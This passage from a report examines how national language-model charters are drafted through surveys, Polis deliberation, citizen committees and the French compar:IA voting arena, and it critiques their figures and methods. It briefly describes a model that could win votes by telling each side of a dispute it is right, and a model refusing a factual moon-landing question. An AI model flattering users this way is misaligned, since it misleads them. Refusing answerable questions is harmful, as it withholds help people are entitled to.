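Several of the printed figures are inconsistent. The average agreement is given as 97.3%, but the eleven agreement rates above it average 96.4%. Some of those rates do not match the answers in the same row. For professional boundaries, 88.1% of respondents said yes and 5.9% said no, which gives an agreement rate of 93.7%, not the printed 92.6%. The printed averages for the five answers add up to 99.5%. With neutral answers included, total agreement averages 91.2% across the rows, not the printed 90.8%.

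The number of respondents is also unclear. According to the text, the team recruited 163 people and used only the answers of the roughly 88% who passed a basic attention check, which would leave about 143. One person in 143 is 0.7%, but the table contains several shares of 0.5%, which require at least about 180 respondents.

Possibly about 185 people took part and 163 of them passed the check, since 163 is 88% of 185. The table would then include the people who failed. If the team excluded them from the agreement rates, that might also explain why the rates do not match the rows. This is a guess that only the individual answers could confirm.

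About nine in ten answers were favourable on any calculation, so none of these errors changes the general result. They still matter because the survey is the team's main evidence that the public accepts the charter. Until the team corrects the figures, "about nine in ten" is a safer summary than 97.3%.

### What agreement can and cannot show

No article in the charter provoked the sort of opposition that would show up as a split in the answers. If the team had written that the model should defend banking secrecy, residents would probably have split over it, and the team could have dropped the article before training.

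The high agreement is much weaker evidence that these are the principles residents would have chosen. Hardly anyone would argue that a chatbot should be unclear, inaccurate or useless, so the 99.4% agreement with Article 1 was predictable. People also tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Every article described something its authors considered good, so the survey can't show how large this effect was. Adding one or two deliberately dubious principles would have helped to gauge it. If 60% of respondents had also agreed, say, that a chatbot should always defer to official experts, the high scores for the real articles would be less impressive.

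The survey also cannot show that the values are specifically Swiss, since the team asked nobody outside Switzerland. Austrians or Canadians might have given much the same answers. If anything, support was less firm where the charter is most Swiss. Only 61.0% of respondents gave the strongest yes to collective decision-making, the article on consensus and local solutions, compared with 87.1% for knowledge and reasoning. Swiss people may still care about consensus but think it is a matter for voters and politicians rather than a chatbot.

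The ranking is also hard to interpret because respondents had to consider chatbots in general, not just their use for controversial questions. Someone who mostly asks a chatbot for recipes or homework help will naturally put verified facts first and see little use for an article on resolving value conflicts. That article may matter more than any other on a controversial question, because it covers what the model should do when two principles conflict. Its low rank could mean that residents consider it unimportant or that they had no such conflict in mind. They never saw an answer from Apertus, so they could not judge the charter by its results.

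Finally, the team gave residents no alternatives to choose from, and it does not report dropping or rewording any article after the survey. It could fairly reply that it never called the survey a vote, and that publishing a charter together with the objections to it is already more open than the usual practice. Schlag, one of the project's leaders, criticises the industry in a set of slides, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, because a few people decide models' behaviour in private. Only a few people wrote the Swiss charter too, so the slides' description of it as "our current view" of how AI models should behave is more accurate than the technical report's "shared Swiss values".

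### How to ask better questions

A better survey would make respondents choose between things they might want. There are three ways to do this, and each measures something different.

Paired trade-offs show which principle people would give up when they cannot have both. Eleven articles make 55 possible pairs, most of which seldom conflict, so the team would first have to find the pairs that conflict. It could have the judge model score the same answers under each article separately, then select the pairs where different answers score highest. The survey would then describe a situation and ask residents which answer is better, since few people can say in the abstract whether autonomy matters more than safety.

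The team can use rival wordings to test whether people support a particular rule or would approve of anything sensible. A rival to clause 7.6 might be "describe gradual and radical proposals on equal terms". The team could show the existing clause to a random half of the respondents and the rival to the other half, and ask both groups the original question. If nine in ten approved of each version, their approval would give no reason to prefer either, and the team would then have to show people both versions side by side and ask them to pick one. It should also get critics of the charter to write some of the rivals, because drafters are rarely good at arguing against their own text.

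Concrete answers show whether people still like a principle when they see what it does. A resident may agree that a chatbot should not give legal advice and then be annoyed when it refuses to help her. The article on professional boundaries is a good place to start because it had the lowest agreement rate and its clauses differ greatly. Clause 6.2, which forbids the model to pose as a licensed professional, is hard to object to. The clause against advice on a specific case (6.3) is more debatable, especially for people who cannot afford a lawyer. It also conflicts with clause 1.5, under which the model should offer clear steps to anyone who asks for guidance.

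The following invented item combines all three methods:

> A tenant in Zurich tells a chatbot that her landlord has announced a rent increase of 150 francs a month in an ordinary letter. She cannot afford a lawyer and wants to know whether she has to pay.
>
> Answer A: The increase is probably invalid, because landlords in Switzerland have to announce increases on an official form. Keep paying the old rent and tell your landlord why. Here is a letter you can send.
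>
> Answer B: Landlords in Switzerland have to announce increases on an official form, and tenants can take a dispute to the conciliation authority free of charge. I cannot assess your own case, so please ask a tenants' association before you decide what to pay.
>
> 1. Which answer should the chatbot give? (Definitely A, probably A, probably B, definitely B, neither, don't know)
>
> 2. Suppose that advice like Answer A turns out to be wrong in one case out of twenty. Which answer should the chatbot give then? (Same choices)
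>
> 3. Which rule would you prefer for legal questions in general? (The chatbot should explain the law but not advise on individual cases; the chatbot should advise on individual cases and say how sure it is; neither; don't know)

Both answers contain the same rule about the form, so the choice depends mainly on whether the chatbot should apply it to the tenant's case. In the second question, the team could vary the error rate, for example one case in a hundred for some respondents and one in five for others. The team would then see roughly how reliable the model has to be before most people want its advice.

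The first option in the third question is close to the current clause 6.3. A respondent who chooses it but prefers Answer A likes the rule in general but dislikes its consequences. If many people answered this way, the team would have a good reason to rewrite the clause, perhaps with an exception for low-risk questions where free help exists. The original survey could not have revealed this, because the same people would probably have answered "usually/probably yes" to the whole article.

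Questions of this kind take longer to read, so each person can answer only a few, and the team would need far more than 163 respondents. The choice of cases also influences the result. More respondents would favour caution in a question about the right dose of a heart medicine than in one about rent, and an organiser who wanted a particular outcome could select cases that favour it. Drawing the cases at random from real user questions would reduce this risk. Respondents would still only be choosing among options that someone else had written, so some projects let the public draft the rules as well.

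### The promise to open the charter

According to the preamble, the charter will adapt "through participatory refinement". Hernández-Cano and colleagues also plan to open it to a "democratized process" in which other institutions, communities and stakeholders would help develop the principles. They give no date and do not say who would decide if the participants disagreed.

There is no public sign that this process had begun when version 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the release announcement, mentions feedback from the first version and describes new abilities, such as understanding images and audio, but does not mention the charter or any public consultation about it. The peer-reviewed paper on Apertus, which EPFL and its partners presented at a conference the same month, still listed learning about people's diverse preferences, in several languages, as future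 work.

Nothing seems to have changed since then. The latest news on the project's home page, which EPFL runs with its partners, covers the model's new features, a summit of open-source developers and services that host Apertus. Volunteers can join Hack Apertus hackathons, but the teams there build applications and do not revise the model's principles. A consultation could be under way without an announcement, and there may be more information in the technical report on version 1.5, which was due within weeks of the release according to the model card, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*.

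For now, a resident who objects to clause 7.6 has no announced procedure for proposing a change.

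## Drafting the rules through public deliberation

Unlike the Swiss survey, several projects have asked members of the public to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. The organisers then edit the most widely supported ones into a charter. They usually call this process deliberation, which means that people hear information and each other's reasons before they decide, but some of these projects gave participants little opportunity to hear either.

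The best-documented example is a consultation of about 1,000 Americans that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. The two organisations then trained a language model on the participants' rules, and believe they were the first to do this with principles from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the decisions involved, most of which a government would also face.

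### From recruitment to charter

The organisers first decided that the charter would belong to adult Americans. A survey company recruited 1,002 people who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them by race. The organisers also turned away people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not distort the sample much, but by their own figures only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so they may have excluded a large minority. This would matter more for a national model, since people who never talk about AI may still encounter it at the town hall.

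Participants then received instructions, a page of frequently asked questions and an explanation that their rules would be used to train a chatbot. They had no expert briefing and no discussion. They worked on a version of Polis, a website that shows people short statements and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add statements for others to vote on but cannot reply to anyone, which prevents quarrels but also means that nobody has to give reasons for their views.

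The organisers provided 21 example statements to show participants what a useful one looked like. In earlier trials without examples, people were confused and proposed rules unrelated to a chatbot's behaviour. Seven of the 21 came from Anthropic's existing charter. Others took positions that many people would reject, for instance that the AI should protect free speech even when the content is offensive. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

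Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34, which does not match their totals). Moderators then kept 275 of the statements, about a quarter. Most removals were routine, such as duplicates and insults, but the moderators also dropped requests that a charter could not fulfil, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. A public institution should publish removals of this kind with the reasons, because residents may be asking for something that the developers could build.

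After the researchers selected the statements with the broadest support, three people independently merged those that expressed the same idea and then resolved their differences. The researchers then rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers, because Anthropic's training method requires that form. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

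Even this light editing changed the weight of people's views. If 50 participants had asked for honesty in different words, the charter would mention honesty once. Anthropic's own charter, by contrast, uses "harmless" six times. The researchers merged duplicates deliberately, because participants had not seen every earlier statement and repeated some by accident.

Editors also have to decide how specific the rules should be. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing charters for AI, cites earlier research which found that a few general principles about the good of humanity are enough to make a model fairly harmless, while specific principles give more control over details. A national charter mostly needs specific principles, because its purpose is to settle matters on which countries differ.

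### How Polis finds agreement across groups

Polis first identifies which participants vote alike, then finds statements supported by people whose opinions otherwise differ. In a simple headcount, by contrast, a large group can outvote a small one on every statement.

The software records each participant's votes as a row of numbers, for instance 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduces each row to two numbers while preserving as much as possible of the differences between people. The software can then place everyone on a map, with people who vote alike close together. Next, k-means clustering divides the people into groups. It sets a centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its members and repeats this until the groups stop changing. The groups depend only on votes,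 so age, party and language don't directly affect them.

The software then gives each statement a score called group-aware consensus. For each group, it estimates the probability that a random member agrees with statement *s*, and it multiplies these probabilities together:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × …

The score is 1 if everyone in every group agrees and 0 if any group contains nobody who agrees.

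Suppose 100 people in Taiwan vote on rules for a national chatbot, and Polis divides them into groups of 70 and 30. The statements and figures in this table are invented.

| Statement | Agree in group of 70 | Agree in group of 30 | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot should write "China", never "the mainland" | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| The chatbot should use whichever name the user uses | 70% | 60% | 67% | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
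| The chatbot should tell users when historians disagree | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

The rule "always write China" has slightly more supporters than "use the user's name for it", but it scores less than half as much on group-aware consensus because most of the smaller group rejects it. Group size does not affect the score, so 30 people can block a rule that 70 want.

This protects only the groups that the software finds. A representative sample of 1,000 Swiss residents would include about five Romansh speakers, who would be unlikely to form their own group when the software divides everyone into two or three. If all five opposed a rule about minority languages, its score would barely change. To protect them, an organiser would have to recruit more Romansh speakers and count their votes separately.

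The number of groups also affects how strict a cut-off is. In the American experiment, the software found two groups, and the lowest-scoring statement in the charter scored 0.723. A statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agree with it. With three groups, about 90% of each would have to agree, so a cut-off that suits one consultation may be too strict for another.

Huang and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.723 to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's charter. They counted 95 separate ideas there and accepted the public's highest-scoring statements until those also contained 95, because they thought the training software was more likely to work with a text of similar length. They accepted fewer than half of the 275 statements.

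A charter drafted this way covers mainly what people already agree on. In the invented Taiwanese vote, only the rule about historians would pass a cut-off of 0.723, so the charter would have no rule on what to call China. The chatbot would still need to use some name, and either the developers would choose it or the model's training text would determine it.

### The American charter and the model trained on it

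The American participants agreed on much but not everything, with scores averaging 0.64 and falling as low as 0.04. The process could therefore show that the public rejected a rule, which the Swiss survey was unlikely to do.

About half of the ideas in the public's charter also appeared in Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity more, for example with a rule that favours the more impartial answer on any subject. The public also wanted answers that are easy to understand and suitable for people with disabilities, while Anthropic's charter had rules against discrimination but did not focus specifically on accessibility. More than half of the public's rules described what the chatbot should do, whereas Anthropic's focused on what it should avoid.

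To see what difference this made, the researchers trained one model on the public's charter and another on the company's, with the same data, settings and number of training steps. The two models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% correct with the public's charter, 72.4% with the company's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' safety scores differed by 22 points, a small gap equivalent on the usual scale to winning about 53 comparisons out of 100. But Huang and colleagues label the measure "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model was safer.

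The researchers tested for bias by presenting each model with ambiguous situations and checking whether it used stereotypes to fill in missing information. The public's model had a lower bias score in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. This fits the public's rules on accessibility, but chance may have contributed because there was only one model for each charter.

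Under a charter from a representative sample, the model's answers to survey questions about American politics resembled those of every political group slightly less, by two to three percentage points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. This seems to be the impartiality that participants had asked for. Developers of national models should consider that residents who want a chatbot to respect local values may not want it to share their political views.

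The public's model was more forthcoming than the one with the company's charter on questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists consider the landing real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers chose such questions to bring out differences, so the examples illustrate the charters' effects but not how common they were. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its charter, and *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles. Huang and colleagues also left the model to balance conflicting rules.

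### Taiwan's alignment assemblies

In Taiwan, the government organised the deliberation, and a minister said that it shaped a national model. In May 2023 the Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, joined the "alignment assemblies" run by the Collective Intelligence Project. The aim was to give everyone a say in the direction of AI, according to the ministry's *Alignment Assemblies*. *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, by PDIS, the team that maintains Taiwan's version of Polis, explains that an online Polis round in July set the agenda for two workshops, and that the organisers planned to publish the records to help train models that fit Taiwan's experience.

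By 1 August, there were 126 statements and 403 people had cast 8,591 votes, according to a draft of the Ministry of Digital Affairs' results page, *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*. Polis placed 260 of the voters in three groups, one optimistic about AI, one fairly neutral and one that valued contact between people. Agreement was high on many points. Of the 145 people who voted on whether AI-generated content should name its sources, 95% thought it should. A developer could easily turn this into a rule for a chatbot. But 92% agreed that civil servants should have training before they use AI for official business, which is a matter for their employer.

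The workshops took place in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September, with 95 participants in all. Unlike the Americans, these participants could discuss the issues. Actors first performed a short play about problems such as an employee entering AI-made pictures in a competition, and facilitators then led conversations at small tables. The themes included regulation, copyright, open data and education. One aim was to revise the entry rules of the Ideathon, an ideas competition, now that people could use AI to produce their entries.

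These themes are mostly about what society should do with AI. An assembly on TAIDE's charter would have needed questions about how the chatbot should answer, such as what it should tell a pupil who asks whether Japanese rule was good for Taiwan. Afterwards, the organisers recommended covering only one topic next time. vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, the report of another Taiwanese deliberation project, similarly recommends following a broad discussion with narrower ones that feed into specific decisions.

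The participants were also far from typical. About 61% were men, more than 87% were under 50, and over 60% worked in digital technology or design. Most had entered the Ideathon and volunteered for the workshops, and the rest were invited experts. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' official report, *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, calls the participants "sufficient to serve as the legitimate foundation" for national governance. The figures are easier to reconcile with the report's later acknowledgement that participants came from specific target groups and that designers were heavily overrepresented.

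Tang has described the link to TAIDE in several ways. In 2024 Tang said that the online and face-to-face sessions had co-created a constitutional document for training TAIDE, and that people could already download a pilot model. In Turan and Tang's *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, Tang instead mentioned using transcripts of the workshop videos "to constitutionally align TAIDE", and confirmed that this meant Anthropic's method. Elsewhere Tang spoke of "constitutional guidelines" for the science minister's language model. These accounts may all be accurate, but to turn the transcripts into a constitutional document, somebody would have had to extract rules from hours of conversation and decide which ones to keep.

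According to Tang, people in Taipei and Tainan had "very different expectations" of AI's role in the community. Anyone drafting a single charter would have had to reconcile those expectations or choose between them.

The charter does not seem to be public. The draft results page links to the Polis votes and to Talk to the City, a tool for exploring what participants said, but not to a list of principles for TAIDE. The National Science and Technology Council, not the Ministry of Digital Affairs, was responsible for building the model. The ministry's *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues* reports that the council's minister attended the September workshop. The council therefore knew about the assemblies, but its minister's attendance does not show that the engineers used the results.

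When the council released a new version of TAIDE in April 2024, it said that the programme took Taiwanese culture and values into account (Taipei Times, 2024). A model could acquire these from Taiwanese training texts without any charter, so TAIDE's Taiwanese traits don't show that the assemblies changed it either. Tang's repeated statements are good evidence that the ministry meant to pass on the public's views and that some work was under way. To show that the assemblies changed TAIDE, the developers would have to publish the principles, explain how they used them in training and compare the model with a version trained without them.

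A separate Taiwanese assembly in March 2024 had a much better claim to represent the public. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages at random, received 1,760 valid responses and selected people to match the population by gender, age and place of residence. A panel of seven scholars advised on the reading material before 447 people met online in 44 groups. However, they discussed how large internet platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The participants debated fines, self-regulation and certification, and had no part in writing TAIDE's rules. The assembly is still a useful model because it shows that Taiwan could bring together a broad sample of the public for an informed discussion of a chatbot's behaviour.

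### A charter that records disagreement

Polis leaves divisive statements out of the charter, but Beltoft and colleagues, the Danish researchers who proposed a "living constitution" for national models, would include them. Citizens would propose and challenge rules, a committee of citizens and developers would deliberate on them, and each rule in the charter would have one of three labels.

A rule is "settled" if the committee reaches agreement without serious objections. Most rules should be settled, and those that rest on human rights would be settled from the start. A rule is "contested" if people still disagree in good faith after deliberation. The charter then contains a main version and at least one minority version, with a note on who supports each and why. A rule is "underdetermined" if the committee deliberately leaves a question open. For example, if a model may operate in countries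 with different data protection laws, the charter could require it to comply with whichever law applies without trying to reconcile them.

School meals could be the subject of a contested rule. In 2016 the council of Randers, a Danish town, decided that public institutions such as kindergartens should keep pork on the menu, which set off a national argument. A hypothetical rule for when a kindergarten asks the national model for a weekly menu might have the main version "suggest traditional Danish dishes, including pork" and the minority version "suggest dishes that all the children can eat".

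Anyone who wanted this rule marked as contested would have to show that the disagreement over it met three conditions. The disagreement must persist once people are well informed. It must belong to a group with a shared position in society, in this case perhaps Muslim and Jewish parents, and not only to a few individuals. It must also concern values, so a dispute about how much protein children need would not qualify. The conditions are strict because a committee could otherwise avoid every hard decision by calling the rule contested.

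The same committee would write both versions, since a minority text by less skilled drafters would be easier to dismiss. Its members would review contested rules regularly and could make a minority version the main one, much as later courts sometimes adopt a judge's dissenting opinion. Publishing both versions would also let outsiders spot an unfair process, because they could see whether the same group's wishes were the minority version in every edition.

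The weak point is how the model should handle a rule with two versions. Beltoft and colleagues suggest it could present both positions, follow the main version unless an operator selects the other, or leave the decision to a person. They do not want the charter to choose among these options, because different rules call for different treatment. But the choice matters as much as the rule's wording. If the model follows the main version by default, most kindergartens will get menus with pork, and the minority version will affect only those that know about the setting. The engineers or operators who choose the default will have decided the dispute in practice.

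The researchers would base a first draft on existing law, professional ethics and surveys. In a 2016 survey of 300,000 Danes, for example, the top values were the welfare society, freedom, trust, equality before the law and gender equality. Professional ethics may be more useful, because doctors, journalists and social workers have spent decades working out what such values require in difficult cases.

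### How well the Danish process resists sabotage

Beltoft and colleagues tested the process against hostile participants in a simulation, without real citizens or a trained model. Its 1,000 simulated citizens submit 20 proposals in each of 100 rounds to the committee of 50. In the main version, developers and citizens chosen by lot each hold half of the seats. Every proposal is either harmful or harmless, and honest members judge this correctly 85% of the time. Bad actors on the committee vote for harmful proposals and against harmless ones 95% of the time.

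The researchers tried three attacks. In a "capture" attack, bad actors propose harmful rules. In a "dilution" attack, they propose mostly harmless rules but flood the committee with false claims that existing rules are contested. In a mixed attack, half of the bad actors use each method. A run counted as a success if at least 90% of the charter's rules were harmless, and the process counted as robust if at least 95% of runs succeeded. The process stayed robust when bad actors made up as much as 55% of the citizens under capture, 65% under the mixed attack and 80% under dilution.

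These figures are less impressive than they seem. Honest developers hold half the committee's seats, so when 55% of citizens are bad actors, bad actors fill only about 28% of the seats on average.

The voting rules largely explain the results. If *b* of the 50 members are bad actors, the expected number of votes for a harmful proposal is

0.15 × (50 − *b*) + 0.95 × *b* = 7.5 + 0.8*b*.

A proposal needs 25 votes, so an average harmful proposal passes once there are 22 bad actors on the committee. At about the same point, the committee starts to reject harmless proposals, and the charter fills up with harmful ones. The third column of the table shows this calculation for different committees. The last column shows the simulated results under the mixed attack when at least 75% of citizens are bad actors.

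| Seats held by developers | Seats held by citizens | Bad actors among citizens needed for 22 seats | Median share of harmless rules in the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 44% | 0.00 |
| 25% | 37 or 38 | about 59% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 25 | 88% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 12 or 13 | impossible | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0 | impossible | 1.00 |

Without a large bloc of honest developers, the typical charter under heavy attack contains almost no harmless rules. By the same formula, if the 25 developers on a committee evenly divided between developers and citizens were the bad actors, they could pass harmful rules without any citizen's help.

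The results also depend partly on chance. Under capture, with 60% bad actors, the typical charter was still 98% harmless, but more than a quarter of the runs failed. The simulation draws the committee once and keeps it for all 100 rounds, so if the lottery happens to select too many bad actors, the damage probably lasts. A real institution could replace some members at regular intervals.

The 80% tolerance of dilution depends on what the researchers counted as failure. Dilution harms the process by wasting the committee's time, so a charter can be free of harmful rules just because few rules of any kind pass. Averaged over all levels of sabotage, only 40% of harmless proposals entered the charter under dilution, compared with 67% under capture.

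The committee could not keep up even when everyone was honest. It could handle 20 items per round, but citizens submitted 20 new proposals per round in addition to claims that rules were contested. By the end, an average of 465 items were waiting. A government that copied the plan would need a larger staff, several committees or a limit on proposals, and each of these would affect whose ideas were considered.

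The simulation's assumption that every rule has a hidden fact about whether it is harmful or harmless is the hardest part to apply to real life. It may work for a proposal to help people make weapons, but Danish parents disputing kindergarten menus have no such fact to discover. To model their dispute, the simulation would have to label each version harmful or harmless in advance, and honest members would then identify the correct label 85% of the time.

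## Letting the public vote on a model's answers

People can also influence language models without discussing principles. On compar:IA, a French government website, anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Researchers call such a site an arena. The best known is the American Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, and the French team used its code to build the first version of compar:IA.

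France's Ministry of Culture runs compar:IA jointly with DINUM, the government's digital affairs directorate. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), who work on the service, describe it in *compar:IA*. It began as an effort to give developers French training data without infringing copyright. Preference data in French was particularly scarce. In one well-known open collection of a million chatbot conversations, only 1.5% were in French.

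### How a vote works

A visitor needs no account but has to tick a box agreeing that others may reuse the data. She then goes through four steps:

1. She types a question or request of any kind. The French site offers suggestions, but visitors use them for fewer than 6% of queries.
2. Two models answer, and the site shows the answers side by side without naming the models. She can continue the conversation with both for as long as she likes.
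3. She reacts to individual messages, votes for the conversation she preferred overall, or does both.
4. The site reveals which models she was talking to, describes them and estimates how much electricity their answers used.

Hiding the models' names until the end stops people from voting for a model because its brand is famous. Revealing them afterwards serves the project's other aim of teaching the public that many models exist and that they differ. Teachers and librarians can also use the site in a workshop called Les Duels de l'IA, where a group discusses the two answers.

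### What the site has collected

The site opened in October 2024. By 7 February 2026 it had received more than 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, and it offered 104 models, 29 of them proprietary. About 89% of the material was in French and 9% in English.

The newer figures are undated and do not fit the older ones neatly. The counter on the French Ministry of Culture's voting site shows 226,277 votes, with a goal of 300,000. The ministry's dataset page lists about 208,000 preferences, 675,000 pairs of answers and more than 115 models. The vote and preference counts are below the 250,000 given by Termignon and colleagues, but the number of votes has probably not fallen. Termignon and colleagues apply their figure to votes alone in some places, and to votes and reactions together in another. An earlier ministry listing, *Jeux de données compar:IA*, had 149,000 votes and 92,800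 reactions, or almost 242,000 in total. "Over 200,000" is therefore a safer figure for the votes themselves.

That is still a large collection. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, an open release of votes from the American site, contains 128,287.

Most of the French prompts have little to do with national values. Science and technology account for 18% of the topic labels and education for 14%, compared with 6% for politics and government and 7% for society and human rights. A developer who wants disputed questions would have to pick them out, but there are enough to make this worthwhile. The politics label alone appears about 53,000 times.

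Schools probably explain some of this pattern, and their share may grow. PIX, a national platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site this way in 2026. If one in ten voted once, they would add 150,000 votes. Termignon and colleagues emphasise that participation is voluntary and unpaid, but pupils who vote because a teacher assigned it are not really volunteers.

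Before publishing a conversation, the team has a language model check it for personal or sensitive information. If the model finds any, the team leaves out the entire conversation, along with its votes and reactions, which removes about 5% of conversations. The team decided against blacking out names and addresses because the software might miss some, or the remaining text might still identify the person. Anyone who finds personal data in a published conversation can report it on a public form.

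The filter is sensible, but it makes the data less useful for studying values. It is more likely to remove a conversation in which a woman describes her own divorce and asks what she owes her husband than one about divorce law in general. Some people will not ask personal questions at all because they know the ministry may publish them. The team expects the same reluctance at work, so the data are of little use for judging how well a model would serve a lawyer, a nurse or a civil servant.

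### What happens to the votes

Visitors read on the site that by voting they will "help improve the AI models", but they can do so only indirectly. They compare models from many companies, and their votes do not steer a French state model. The ministry publishes the votes for developers anywhere to use.

Developers cannot train on everything they download. The data carry Etalab 2.0, the French government's standard open licence, but the makers of proprietary models and some open models allow others only to analyse or evaluate their answers. Ordinary preference training needs the text of both answers, so a vote might be unusable for it if either model is restricted. If the site paired its 104 models evenly, about 48% of the pairs would include at least one of the 29 proprietary models, and the restricted open models would raise the share of affected pairs.

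In those cases, a developer can still put the voters' questions to an unrestricted model and collect new judgements of its answers, but this leaves the original votes unused.

By February, 778 people had requested access to the data on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The team surveyed those who had asked by October 2025 and received 25 replies, including 17 from academics and five from private companies. Eight respondents said they had used the data to train models, and others had used it for research or evaluation. The survey shows that some people reuse the data, but it drew too few replies to show how much. The ministry also offers the data on a French government site that doesn't require an access request, so the Hugging Face count misses some users.

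Termignon and colleagues thank AI laboratories that used compar:IA's data without announcing it, but they do not name a model trained on the votes. The votes contribute to a public resource that might improve a model, but no published study seems to have measured whether training on them makes a model better in French or closer to French opinion.

Since November 2025, the team has also adapted the interface to other languages. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open technology for public benefit, lists deployments under way in Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania. The team hopes to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes for each new language. The partner countries have not yet agreed how to govern the service together.

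### From votes to a ranking

compar:IA also turns the votes into a public ranking of models, which it updates every week. It cannot simply count each model's wins, because one model may have faced stronger opponents than another. The team therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a score. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, the probability that a voter prefers A is

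P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 0.5 when they are equal and approaches 1 as *a* rises further above *b*.

Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 64 prefer A. The software looks for the scores that make this result most likely. With only two models, those are the scores for which the formula gives exactly 0.64. Solving it for the difference gives

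*a* − *b* = ln(64 / 36) ≈ 0.575

Arenas usually multiply such differences by about 174 to get rounder numbers, so A would lead B by 100 points. But the size of that lead is uncertain after only a hundred votes. The usual 95% margin of error runs from about 55% to 73% support for A, or a lead of roughly 30 to 175 points.

The method also lets an arena rank models that nobody has compared directly. Suppose B also beats a third model, C, by 64 votes to 36, and nobody has compared A with C. The scores then put A 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win about 76 of 100 votes. compar:IA needs this method because 104 models form 5,356 possible pairs, and even 250,000 votes spread evenly would give each pair only about 47.

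The prediction for A and C depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model's appeal. But C might be much better than A at poetry and much worse at tax questions, in which case the ranking would depend on what visitors ask. A single score can also hide a minority's preferences if the majority votes differently.

Rankings can also be inaccurate when some models receive far more votes than others. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test in which researchers calculated rankings from part of two vote collections and checked them against the remaining votes. Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had been in a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, was more consistent when the numbers differed. A site that keeps adding models will always have some with far fewer votes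 than others, so the French team would do well to test its ranking in the same way.

### The argument over the first ranking

The team published its first ranking in November 2025, together with PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. Mistral Medium 3.1, a French model, came first. Two of Google's Gemini models followed, ahead of models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was seventh, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet was not in the top ten.

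aivancity, a French school of artificial intelligence, objected that the ranking measured popularity and not performance. Voters can't be expected to check whether an answer is true, and they may take a warm tone or a familiar turn of phrase as a sign of quality. Models trained on a lot of French text, such as Mistral's, also have an advantage. The school recommended its own rankings instead, which gives it an interest in the dispute. It also claimed that Google's models were in the middle of the ranking, although by its own account they came second and third.

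The objection about facts is sound, because someone who asks when France abolished the death penalty usually doesn't know the year, and so can't tell that an answer with the wrong one is worse. The objection about French is weaker, because a country that wants chatbots to write good French should be glad if voters reward the ones that do. But nobody can tell from the votes whether Mistral's model won because of its French, its accuracy or its manner.

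The team does not seem to have answered aivancity directly, but it concedes much of the criticism in a later paper. Termignon and colleagues describe positions in the ranking as "indicative rather than definitive" and its purpose as mainly exploratory and educational. They advise against using it to choose a model for professional tasks.

They also point out a technical unfairness that aivancity did not mention. Open models on the site originally ran without a system prompt, while proprietary models usually came with one. One open model, Chocolatine, needed a custom prompt to perform comparably. Some of the outside companies that run the models for compar:IA may also use compressed versions without disclosing it. The site's rules on system prompts are now more consistent, but its older votes were cast under the earlier rules.

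### Why people prefer an answer

The team lists several other things that may influence a vote. For example, a woman might ask compar:IA whether to address her new manager with the informal "tu" or the formal "vous". One model replies in two sentences that she should say "vous" until the manager suggests otherwise. The other gives the same advice in 300 words, with headings, a list of exceptions and a smiling emoji. If she votes for the second answer, training a model on her vote will make it wordier without teaching it anything about French manners.

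Voters tend to favour answers that are long, confident, chatty or neatly formatted, even when the information is no better. Earlier studies also found that the opening lines of an answer disproportionately affect people's judgement, and that people like answers that agree with them. Agreement is a particular problem for a project on values, because a model could win votes from both sides of a dispute by telling each side it is right.

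Speed may also affect the votes. The site shows the answers only when both are ready, but a slow model can still make a visitor lose interest. Some people probably vote without reading both answers to the end, which makes them more likely to judge by length or layout.

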